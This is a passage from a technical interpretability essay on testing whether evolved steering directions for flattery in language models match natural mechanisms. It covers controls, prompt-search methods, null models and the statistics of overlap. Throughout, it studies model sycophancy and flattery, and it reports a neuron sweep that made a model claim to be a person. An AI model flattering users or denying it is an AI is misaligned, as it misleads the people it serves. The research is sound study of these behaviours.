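Finally, she tests for use by ablating v. She generates replies with and without ablation, and the same judge labels both sets without knowing which is which. Removing everything along v may itself create an unnatural state if h·v is normally far from zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, raise this concern about setting components to zero, and in their main experiments they substitute average activations. The equivalent here is to replace h with

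h − (h·v − m)v,

where m is the average of h·v in natural runs without flattery. The new activation has the value m along v and is otherwise unchanged.

She also needs to ablate random directions that account for as much variation in the activations as v does, since any large disturbance might make replies blander. Suppose flattery falls from 12% of replies to 4% when she ablates v, but only to 11% when she ablates the random directions, and the answers about metre remain correct. This would be good but not conclusive evidence that the behaviour depends on v, because ablating a direction can disturb a computation that didn't use it, as in the three-number network. To claim a shared mechanism, she would also need experiments on the later components.

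### A positive and a negative control

If the test doesn't find v, it may be because the test can't detect any direction. A positive control checks for this by running the test on a behaviour whose direction is already known. Answering in German is a convenient choice. Akar built a contrastive direction from German and English examples, and adding it at the tokens before the reply made Gemma-2-2B answer 27 of 30 English prompts in German. German replies also occur unprompted, when a user writes in German without specifying a language for the reply.

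The researcher would use the same search as for flattery to evolve a direction for German replies, then run the protocol on both that direction and the contrastive one. If only the contrastive one passes, the measurements work but the search has found something else. If neither passes, the measurements may be too insensitive, or the model may not use the contrastive direction in natural runs, since Akar's result shows only that adding it works. The direction for name order in GPT-2 is better established, because researchers have identified the heads that write to it and read from it, but that task involves predicting one word rather than judging whole replies. Almost every word of a German reply displays the behaviour, so a test that detects it might still miss an occasional compliment.

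A negative control is a direction that should fail the test. A random direction is the simplest, but it hasn't been through a search, so it can't have been fitted to the fifty messages about poetry. A better control is a direction evolved for an unrelated behaviour, such as mentioning the weather, using the same messages, layer and penalty for garbled text. If the weather direction also appears to match natural flattery, the test is probably detecting poetry or some general effect of the search.

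Random directions are still worth including as controls, but they can sometimes change a model's behaviour. Saini and colleagues repeated their prompt search with a random direction as the target. In all three models, the rate of sycophancy stayed within two percentage points of the rate with no added prompt. On a test of factual accuracy, however, one model's error rate rose from 58% to 85%. The researcher therefore has to run her controls on flattery itself, because a control that has no effect on one behaviour may affect another.

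### Four designs compared

The protocol compares runs with the behaviour to runs without it. The other three possible designs can support this comparison but not replace it.

| Design | Presence | Association | Use | Shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan ordinary text for high h·v | Yes | Suggestive at best | No | No |
| Contrast runs with and without the behaviour | Yes | Yes | With ablation | With further experiments on later components |
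| Follow v across training checkpoints | Yes | Over the course of training | With ablation at each checkpoint | With further experiments on later components |
| Search for prompts that reproduce the state | Only that text can produce it | No | No | No |

Scanning means computing h·v at every token of a large body of text and reading the passages where it is highest. This takes little compute, needs no examples of flattery, and may reveal something unexpected, such as a strong response to exclamation marks. But most of the text will be other people's writing, so a high value on a flattering letter in a novel shows that the model detects flattery in what it reads, not that it is producing flattery. The top passages can also mislead if the text lacks the pattern that activates v most strongly.

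Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developers saved during training. The researcher could measure the rate of natural flattery and the variation along v at each checkpoint to see whether they rise together. If flattery appeared long before any variation along v, the model must at first have flattered by some other means. A simultaneous rise would be weaker evidence that the model uses v to flatter, because a model acquires many abilities at once. The comparison also assumes that v represents the same concept throughout training, but a concept may gradually move from one direction to another. This design appears to be untried for evolved directions, and it requires checkpoints that most developers don't publish.

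### Searching for prompts that reproduce the state

The fourth design is useful when v rarely appears in ordinary text. The researcher searches for a prompt that puts the model in the evolved state without any intervention on its activations.

Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), an algorithm by Thompson and Sklar, can do this. Saini and colleagues use it to push models away from a contrastive direction for sycophancy. If one reverses the sign, so that the search pushes towards v, the score of a prompt is

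(h·v)/|h| − λ·(average surprise per token),

where h is the activation at the last token and |h| is its length. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprise of about 3, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a surprise of about 11.5. The second term is the fluency penalty, with λ as its weight.

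Saini and colleagues keep a population of 100 prompts of eight tokens each. Every prompt has its own λ, so the population ranges from gibberish with strong effects to more fluent prompts with weaker effects. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token, mutates the prompts with random choices from that list, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. It occasionally restarts all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the search reduced sycophancy from 72% to 50% with gradients, but only to 68% with random replacements.

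Akar's search aims at the whole activation rather than its extent along one direction. The method adds a steering vector and records the resulting activations at the tokens before the reply, in four layers. It then removes the vector and looks for a string that minimises

Σ |a − t|²,

where t is a recorded activation, a is the activation that the string produces in the same place, and the sum covers all the layers and positions. This is a better target for the flattery test, since a prompt could make h·v high and leave the rest of the activation quite unlike the evolved state. With German as the behaviour and Gemma-2-2B as the model, it succeeded on 87% of prompts, against 53% for a method that matched only the angle between the activation and the vector.

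Akar optimised a separate string of 20 tokens for each of the 30 prompts, and the success rate was between 87% and 100% across four small models. Akar also reversed the procedure, subtracting each prompt's activations without the string from its activations with the string to get a new vector. Adding the average of these vectors made Gemma-2-2B answer in German up to 80% of the time. The strings therefore create a state that produces the behaviour. This doesn't prove that the recovered vector is the original one, because more than one direction might produce German.

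Both studies used contrastive directions, which are built from activations on text, so it isn't surprising that other text could reproduce their effects. The check is more informative for evolved directions, but these success rates may not hold for them.

A fluency penalty doesn't guarantee a natural prompt. Saini and colleagues report that their most effective prompts were often fragmentary, multilingual or incoherent. Even a readable prompt may have no obvious connection with its effect, such as "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which they found for reducing sycophancy. In other runs, they started the search from an ordinary sentence. The search changed "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate of sycophancy fell from 71% to 52%. The two prompts are so close in meaning that something other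 than meaning probably explains the difference in rates.

A readable prompt can also be unsuitable because it asks for the behaviour being tested. If the search for flattery produces a prompt ending in "tell me how talented I am", the researcher has shown only that the evolved state occurs when a user asks for praise. Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite a string into fluent text halfway through a search, and success on new prompts in Gemma-2-2B was 97%, compared with 73% without the rewriting. But an obvious way to make a model answer in German using fluent text is to ask it to. The flattery researcher should discard any prompt that a reader would take as a request for compliments.

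### Is prompt search too flexible?

People have suggested this prompt-search check for steering vectors found by a search without labelled examples, but others have objected that it is too easy to pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of eight tokens. For almost any state of the model, one of those strings might produce it, even if no user's message would. Because the prompt search would select text for its effect on v, just as the evolutionary search selected v for its effect on behaviour, success might again show what optimisation can achieve rather than what the model ordinarily does.

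"Almost any state" is probably too strong. Akar also ran a version of the search that could use arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. At a lower steering strength, these vectors made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 97% of the time, compared with 53% for real tokens. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest real token, the model never answered in German. So some inputs had the desired effect, but the search couldn't reproduce them in text, at least within its 250 steps.

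But the objection can hold even if some states are unreachable, provided text can reach unnatural states so often that reaching v means little. To measure this, the researcher can create 100 more targets, each by adding a random direction at the same strength, and run the same prompt search on all of them. If equally fluent prompts get as close to the random targets as to the evolved one, reaching v is no evidence that v is natural. Saini and colleagues' control with a random direction doesn't settle this, because it measured how the prompts affected behaviour rather than how close they came to their target.

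Another check is for the researcher to paraphrase the prompt in her own words. If h·v stays high, the effect probably depends on the prompt's meaning. If only the exact tokens work, the effect is more likely a quirk. But a paraphrase may also fail because the paraphraser did a poor job. When Akar had other models rewrite a finished string for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5.5's version worked 70% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's never worked.

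A successful prompt search can't establish that a circuit occurs naturally, and the definition of a natural run excludes text chosen by a search. The prompts it finds are more useful as clues about where to look. If several of them resemble messages from nervous beginners, the researcher can collect real messages from beginners and put those through the protocol.

### Directions, features or neurons?

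The researcher should also choose the unit in which she compares the evolved and natural cases when she fixes the measure. The simplest unit is the direction v itself, which is also what she ablates. But she can't tell from a single number, h·v, what v consists of or which parts of the model write to it.

A sparse autoencoder can break v into features with readable labels, perhaps praise, poetry and exclamation marks. Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, leaving an error with no interpretation. It may split one concept across several features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that belong to a general one. Applying it across training checkpoints also takes extra computation.

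An autoencoder trained on natural activations may also give odd results on unnatural ones, such as those produced by evolved directions. Saini and colleagues found about 50 active features per token in a model without intervention, and more than 150 after they added a contrastive vector. Some of the extra features may not match their labels.

Neurons are already part of the model. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, h·v is a sum of separate contributions. Neuron j, with activation aⱼ, adds aⱼwⱼ to the stream and so contributes aⱼ(wⱼ·v). The researcher can compare these contributions in natural runs with and without flattery to see which neurons move the model along v. In the evolved case,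 v comes from outside the model rather than from neurons, so she can compare the two cases only in the neurons after the point where she adds it.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons inside the MLP than when built from the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons had used. They tested this on subject-verb agreement, where a Llama model with eight billion parameters has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The result challenges the belief that circuits made of neurons would be too large, which has led many researchers to avoid them.

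They then improved how they selected neurons. Each neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence, multiplied by a gradient that estimates the neuron's effect on the choice of verb. They made the gradient more reliable by treating the model's non-linear steps as linear around each input. With this method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing those neurons' activations with their average activations removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

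In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

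Whether single neurons have clear meanings is more controversial. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most of them do. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, found one main job for about 90% of "neuron poles", which seems to mean that a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a figure of about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% in 2023. According to the newsletter thezvi, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

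The evidence is still preliminary, and the technical paper behind the audit had not appeared when Cammarata published his essay. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *NeuronScope*, describing neurons that respond to several distinct concepts as widespread. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study of misleading patches, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also worries that neurons may do something together that their separate meanings wouldn't reveal.

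For the natural-occurrence test, the worry about combinations matters more than the exact percentage. An evolved direction can slightly affect thousands of neurons, and a correct label for each might not explain why together they produce flattery. The test doesn't require labels, so Arora and colleagues' result is useful even if many neurons are hard to interpret. It suggests that the researcher could describe what follows v with a few hundred units that exist in every run. She would still use the direction for the main measurement and for ablation, and could consult autoencoder features for ideas about what it represents.

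## How much overlap would arise by chance?

To tell whether an evolved direction matches natural flattery, a researcher needs to know how well an unrelated direction would match it. Suppose she builds a contrastive direction u from natural runs with and without flattery, scales it to length one, and finds that its cosine similarity with her evolved direction v is 0.30. That could be overwhelming evidence of a match or close to what chance produces, depending on how the activations are distributed and how many comparisons she made.

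### Two random directions

The cosine similarity of two unit vectors u and v is their dot product. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so if v is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

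At d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.30 is 19 standard deviations from zero. Narrower models have a wider spread. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, calculates the distribution for 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036 and about 99.7% of random pairs fall within 0.108 of zero. The smallest GPT-2's residual stream also has 768 dimensions, which explains the baseline of about 0.03 that Makelov and colleagues used.

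### Activations use fewer dimensions than they have

The figure of 19 standard deviations is misleading if u and v both tend to lie along the few directions in which activations vary most. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and suppose that u and v are independent draws from a cloud with this covariance, centred on zero. Then u·v has variance tr(Σ²), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and each vector has an average squared length of tr Σ. Dividing u·v by the two lengths gives a cosine with a variance of roughly 1/D, where

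D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

Statisticians call D the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it to measure effective dimension, because it equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and d when the variation is the same in every direction. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reaches the same idea by starting from the cosines, noting that one over their variance gives an effective dimension.

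At D = 50 the standard deviation is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.30 is about two standard deviations from zero. If the cosines were normally distributed, unrelated pairs would be at least that far from zero about 3% of the time. D can easily fall this low. It is about 50 when a single direction accounts for 14% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly across the other 4,095. In that case the normal distribution also understates how often large cosines occur, so the researcher should draw real pairs and count how often their cosines are this far from zero.

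Language models do have dominant dimensions of this kind. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing between one and five of them completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes a correction called whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening makes the 1/√d baseline more reasonable, but it also amplifies the noise in directions where the activations originally varied very little.

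D is not always the right value to use, though. If v is equally likely to point in any direction, the standard deviation is 1/√d however unevenly u is distributed, because the argument about rotating the axes works for any u. CMA-ES often starts with candidates spread evenly in all directions, and selection may or may not then move them towards directions with a lot of natural variation. The researcher can only find out by running her search with a different objective and examining what it produces.

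The effective dimension D also matters for presence, the claim that activations vary along v in natural runs. The variance along a direction drawn from the activation cloud averages about d/D times the variance along a random direction, or 82 times when d = 4,096 and D = 50. An evolved direction with ten times the variance of a random one might therefore seem clearly present, even though activations vary much less along it than along a typical difference between two ordinary texts.

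### The best of 32,768 features

Many researchers would compare v with every feature in a sparse autoencoder and report the closest, which is a much easier test to pass. Suppose the autoencoder has 32,768 features, all unrelated to v. The largest of 32,768 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.15 standard deviations above the mean, so at d = 4,096 the best match would have an expected cosine of about 0.065.

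To keep the chance of a false match at 5%, she needs a cosine threshold of about 0.073, which each feature has only a 0.05/32,768 chance of exceeding. The expected best match grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If she searched 32 layers with 32,768 features in each, about a million in all, it would rise only to 0.076, still far below a cosine of 0.30.

The lower effective dimension matters more. In 50 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.55, so a best match of 0.30 would be worse than expected by chance. This calculation is rough because real features are neither independent of each other nor distributed like activations. A safer method is to find the best-matching feature for each null direction in the same way and compare v's best match with those.

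*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds parts of the activations that correlate with whether the review is positive, each with a nominal p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes this particular error.

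### How many heads would two circuits share?

For circuits, the researcher counts shared components. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. Suppose an evolved circuit contains 20 of them and a circuit found in natural runs contains 26. If the two were unrelated, each head in the evolved circuit would have a 26/144 chance of also being in the natural one, so the circuits would share 20·26/144, or about 3.6, heads on average.

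The full distribution is the hypergeometric, which describes draws without replacement. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses it to test whether two circuits overlap more than chance. With N heads in the model and circuits of n and K heads, the probability of sharing exactly k is

C(K, k)·C(N − K, n − k)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example the standard deviation is 1.6. Seven or more shared heads would occur about 4% of the time, and ten or more about once in 2,500.

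Large circuits overlap much more by chance. The sine circuit that PATCHES evolved has 57 of roughly 117 components, and two random sets of 57 would share about 28, nearly half of each set. Matching half the components would therefore not be evidence against a purely random choice here, although it would be strong evidence in a circuit of 20 heads.

For this reason researchers often report the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share nothing. However, the value expected by chance still depends on the size of the circuits. For the circuits of 20 and 26 heads, the 3.6 heads shared by chance give an index of about 0.09, but for two circuits of 57 components the chance value is about 0.32.

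### Components that almost every task needs

The hypergeometric calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be in a circuit. Suppose that ten of the 144 heads do general work and turn up in the circuit for almost any behaviour. The two circuits then share those ten heads and, on average, 10·16/134 ≈ 1.2 others, or 11.2 in total. The standard formula would give a p-value of about 0.00005 for 11 shared heads, although the circuits have nothing specific in common.

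In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits for different tasks overlap much more than random sets of components would. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, then those that recurred in at least half the examples. Using a gradient-based estimate of each component's importance, they found an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks. For random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's components, it would be about 0.05.

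The shared components matter to the tasks but aren't specific to any of them. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of those were whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that everything later in the model depends on what these blocks do, such as storing knowledge. If a flattery circuit shared 14 MLP blocks with an evolved circuit in that model, the overlap would probably be due more to Llama's general reliance on those blocks than to anything specific to flattery.

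Two circuits can also overlap because they lie in the same layers. If both GPT-2 circuits were confined to the last four layers, which have 48 heads, the expected overlap would be 20·26/48, or nearly 11. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind sycophancy with those behind lying, controls for this with a second null distribution that reassigns heads at random within each layer, keeping the number in each layer fixed. The paper also selects the top √N of a model's N heads for each behaviour, so the average overlap under the simpler null is about one head.

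*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) shows that an overlap can be far greater than chance and still mean little. The study compares important heads in models before and after training to follow instructions. For sets of ten heads, 95% of random pairs of sets had a Jaccard index of about 0.05 or less. Every overlap between the two versions of a model was far above this, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴. That rules out coincidence, but two versions of the same model were already likely to be related.

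The overlap between circuits for two different tasks can depend on the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the heads used to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with those used to name an object's colour. The two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The models have 720 and 1,200 heads respectively, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average in either model. Chance therefore doesn't explain the overlap in GPT-2 Large, but it would usually produce the lack of overlap seen in GPT-2 XL. According to the paper, nobody has a fully satisfactory way to measure how similar two circuits are.

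### What would a true match look like?

The researcher also needs to know how much overlap to expect when two circuits do reflect the same mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) provides one reference point. It studies how four models decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. Circuits found using three different samples of sentences had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1 with one another. Circuits found for a version of the task in which the answers were names had indices of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the original circuits.

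These figures come from comparing circuits that the same method found. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the resulting circuits had an average index of only 0.23, less than half the figure for two different tasks under one method. So if the researcher finds one circuit by evolution and the natural circuit with gradients, a true match might have an index of 0.2, while two evolved circuits for unrelated behaviours might reach 0.5. She should either use the same method for both or measure the chance overlap for her pair of methods.

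Circuits can also overlap because their behaviours are related. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studied operations on strings of symbols, most pairs of circuits had an index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting symbols overlapped more, with indices between 0.36 and 0.42. An overlap of 0.4 with the circuit for natural flattery could therefore mean that the search found a circuit for a related behaviour, such as politeness.

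Comparing neurons rather than whole components would lower the chance overlap. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks, except for the easy and hard versions of the same set of science questions. But the neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit, so a strict neuron-level test might miss a true match.

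### Choosing a null model

A null model generates unrelated objects to compare with the evolved one. A difference between them is more meaningful the more closely the unrelated objects match the evolved one in everything except the property being tested. The main options for directions are below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Null model | What it accounts for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
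| Random directions | The number of dimensions | Uneven activations and everything about the search |
| Covariance-matched directions | Uneven activations | Any connection with a concept or behaviour |
| Contrastive directions for other concepts | Variation that many concepts share, such as tone or length | The search |
| Searches with shuffled fitness | The starting point, layer and search space | Selection for a strong effect |
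| Searches with an unrelated fitness | All of the above, and selection for a strong effect | Little, if the other behaviour is truly unrelated |

To make a covariance-matched direction, the researcher subtracts the activations for one random text from those for another and scales the result to length one. She can make thousands in a few minutes. For directions built from another concept, she might contrast past with present tense, or recipes with legal documents, using the same number of examples as for u.

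In a shuffled search, she runs the same algorithm but randomly reassigns the scores among the candidates in every round. The cloud then drifts without selection, so the result may differ little from a random direction in the space she searched. It is somewhat better to shuffle only the flattery ratings and keep the penalty for garbled text, since that penalty could itself push the search towards natural directions. She can't use either version to test whether directions with strong effects on behaviour generally resemble u. That requires searches for unrelated behaviours, like the one that produced the weather direction.

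*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the result depends on the null model. It trains probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer do much better than guessing, but none do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, apparently because much of the information is available from the words in the review. When the task is identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The same approach wouldn't work for a flattery search, because a network with random weights can't write a coherent reply to score.

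For circuits, the equivalent of a random direction is a random set of connections, which Punzo and colleagues used as a control. At the size where the real circuit first recovered 85% of the behaviour, random circuits did 86 to 94 percentage points worse in the four models. This confirms that the circuit is better than an arbitrary part of the model, but almost any competent search would find a circuit that is. Li and Subramani use a stricter control for ablation, a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Their most informative comparison is still with the circuit for another task, because it was produced by the same full procedure.

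### How many null searches does she need?

If the researcher runs B null searches and b of them match natural flattery at least as well as v does, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the evolved direction itself, because under the null hypothesis it is one more draw. With 19 null searches, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and v gets it only by scoring higher than all 19. With five searches the lowest is 0.17, and she would need 99 to reach 0.01. If she tests ten evolved directions and divides the 5% threshold equally between them, each needs a p-value of 0.005, which requires at least 199 null searches.

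A null search as large as the search in PATCHES tries 10,000 candidates. If each candidate has to answer fifty prompts, one search takes 500,000 replies and 19 take 9.5 million. It makes sense to start with the nulls that need little compute. If v is no closer to u than a typical difference between two texts is, there's no need to run the null searches. If v is closer, but the researcher has enough compute for only five null searches, she should report the five scores next to v's and not describe the result as significant.

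Each null search must also go through every step that followed the real search. If the researcher chose the best of ten layers for the direction v, she has to choose the best of ten for each null direction too. Otherwise the p-value will be too low, however many null searches she runs.

### The fly that lost to its own null model

A study of evolved fly brains shows how a reasonable null model can give the wrong impression. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) tested whether a fruit fly's real brain wiring is a better starting point for evolution than random wiring. Park compressed a published connectome (wiring diagram) into 512 groups of cells plus 1,000 neurons. Simulated flies that started with this brain evolved for 600 generations on the task of finding food, in some cases while avoiding poison and a predator.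 Others started with randomised versions of the same brain.

Park first randomised the wiring using two standard methods. One keeps the number and strength of each group's outgoing connections, and the other keeps the number of connections into and out of each group. By the end of the runs, the flies with random wiring scored 0.22 and 0.20 higher on the fitness scale than those with the real wiring, so the real wiring seemed to be a disadvantage.

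But the randomisation had also given those flies many more direct connections from the smell receptors to the cells that drive movement, so they could react to a smell almost immediately. These connections carry 0.012% of the receptors' output in the real brain, but carried between 10.6% and 10.7% in the randomised brains. Park then randomised only the interior, leaving every connection out of the senses and into the movement cells unchanged. The differences shrank to 0.002 in the real brain's favour and 0.074 against it, both within the ±0.10 that Park had chosen to count as equivalent.

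Further experiments suggest that the shortcut itself raises fitness. Adding it to the real brain raised fitness by 0.44. In a later set of runs, brains with the shortcut scored 0.60 higher than brains without one in which Park had changed the same boundary connections equally often.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Park preregistered mean fitness over the whole run as the main measure, and found no detectable difference from any of the null models on it. Park also chose the ±0.10 range after seeing the first results, and the difference of 0.074 would have failed at a range of ±0.075 once its uncertainty was included. But the experiments that add the shortcut are convincing and don't depend on that range.

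The null models in Park's study had an unfair advantage, but in the natural-occurrence test they will more often have an unfair disadvantage. Besides its relation to natural flattery, a random direction differs from an evolved one in how strongly it affects the model, how coherent it leaves the text, and perhaps how much activations vary along it. If v beats random directions, any of these differences could be the reason. Before relying on a null model, the researcher should measure properties such as effect strength and coherence for v and for the null directions, and check that they are similar.

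### How often does an arbitrary push work?

Another base rate is how often unrelated interventions produce the behaviour. If many of them do, a given intervention that produces it is weak evidence that the intervention acts on the behaviour's natural cause.

A sweep of one language model gives an idea of how often changing a single neuron can alter the identity a model claims. Each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, and each time the model was asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

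Suppose a researcher evolves a direction that makes this model claim to be a person. If 3.9% of her initial candidates had that effect, about 390 out of 10,000 would work even without selection. The model presumably doesn't have thousands of separate natural mechanisms for denying that it is an AI. Many of these directions must either act on the same later computation or disturb the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't.

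The sweep isn't a perfect baseline for an evolved direction. A neuron writes to the residual stream along a direction that training has shaped, so pushing a neuron could have more effect than pushing along a random direction. The rate also depends on the behaviour and the strength of the push. A researcher studying flattery would have to measure her own rate by adding each of a few hundred random directions at the strength her search used and having the same judge label the replies.

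### How much should a match change her mind?

A low p-value means that unrelated directions rarely match as well as v. It doesn't give the probability that v is natural. Calculating that with Bayes' rule also requires estimates of how plausible this was before the test and how often natural directions pass it.

Say that she starts with a probability of 0.2 that v corresponds to the natural mechanism, and that the test detects a true correspondence 80% of the time. If unrelated directions pass 30% of the time, the probability after a match is

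(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16/0.40 = 0.40.

The match has doubled the probability, but v is still more likely to be unrelated. If unrelated directions pass only 3% of the time, the second term in the denominator falls from 0.24 to 0.024, and the probability rises to 0.87. The test detects true matches equally often in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from having fewer false matches.

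No published data justify the starting value of 0.2. It helps to see how much the answer depends on it:

| Probability before the test | After a match, if 30% of unrelated directions pass | After a match, if 3% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

A sceptic and an optimist would disagree widely about whether v is natural after a match on the weak test. After a match on the strong test, both would think v is more likely than not to be natural, although the sceptic would still have serious doubts.

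It takes about 99 null searches without a match to be reasonably confident that the false-match rate is below 3%. If only 19 null searches were run and none matched, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. At that rate, a match would raise a starting probability of 0.2 to only 0.57.

The calculation also treats "natural" as a single claim. If the test measures only association, a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism by less than calculated here.

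### Detecting a rare behaviour

Base rates matter even more if the researcher uses v as a detector that flags a run whenever h·v exceeds some threshold. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the runs in which a behaviour occurs and 1% of the others. If flattery appears in 12% of replies, 92% of the flags would be correct.

Now suppose the behaviour occurs in one run in 10,000. Among a million runs, 100 contain it, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 runs. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

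To measure a rate that low, she needs tens of thousands of natural runs without the behaviour, labelled independently of h·v. With the few hundred conversations that are enough to study common flattery, she couldn't distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. The detector could still save her a lot of reading, because a flagged run is about 89 times as likely as a random one to contain the behaviour. But if she counted every flag as a case, she would overestimate the behaviour's frequency by a factor of 100.

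## Why do overlap and mechanism come apart?

Two directions at right angles can lead a model into the same later state, and two circuits can share most of their components but compute different things. So neither a match far above chance nor one at chance level shows whether the evolved and natural cases work in the same way.

### Eight hundred directions for writing code

A gradient search on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, found more than 800 vectors, nearly all of which make the model write code. The vectors are mutually orthogonal, so any two have a cosine similarity of zero.

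The starting point was a vector from another search, which had no target behaviour and looked for a vector of fixed length that, when added at layer 8, changed the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. One such vector made the model answer a question with Python code instead of prose. The new search looked for other vectors at layer 8 that produced the same average activations at layer 16. To keep the vectors orthogonal, it removed any part of the new vector that lay along an earlier one after each step of gradient descent.

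Although the search used a single prompt, the vectors also worked on others. They became less reliable near the 900th vector, and most of those after about the 1,030th did not produce code. The vectors also had to be much longer than the original, around 20 instead of 7. Some had no visible effect when scaled down to 7.

One proposed explanation is that the model represents a common concept such as code along many directions and uses whichever interferes least with everything else it is representing. The search found fewer close equivalents for a vector that made the model talk like an alien, which fits this explanation. But 800 directions seems like more than a model would need, even for code.

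Another explanation is that the vectors are unnatural states that happen to produce code, which would explain their length. To decide between the two, someone could have the model write a lot of code without intervention and check whether any of the 800 directions are strongly active. Nobody appears to have reported the result of such a natural-occurrence test.

### Could they all contain a little of one direction?

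A third explanation is geometric. Perhaps a single direction d produces code, and each of the 800 vectors has a modest cosine with it. Orthogonal vectors can do this, but there is a limit on how many. If v₁, …, vₘ are orthogonal unit vectors, the squares of their cosines with d add up to at most 1, by the same reasoning as Pythagoras' theorem. If every cosine is at least c, then

m·c² ≤ 1, so m ≤ 1/c².

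At c = 0.3 the limit is 11 vectors. For 800 vectors, c can be at most 1/√800, or 0.035. Cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022, so 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

The extra length partly makes up for this. A vector of length 20 whose cosine with d is 0.035 moves the activations by about 0.7 along d. The original vector, with a length of 7, would move them as far if its cosine with d were 0.1.

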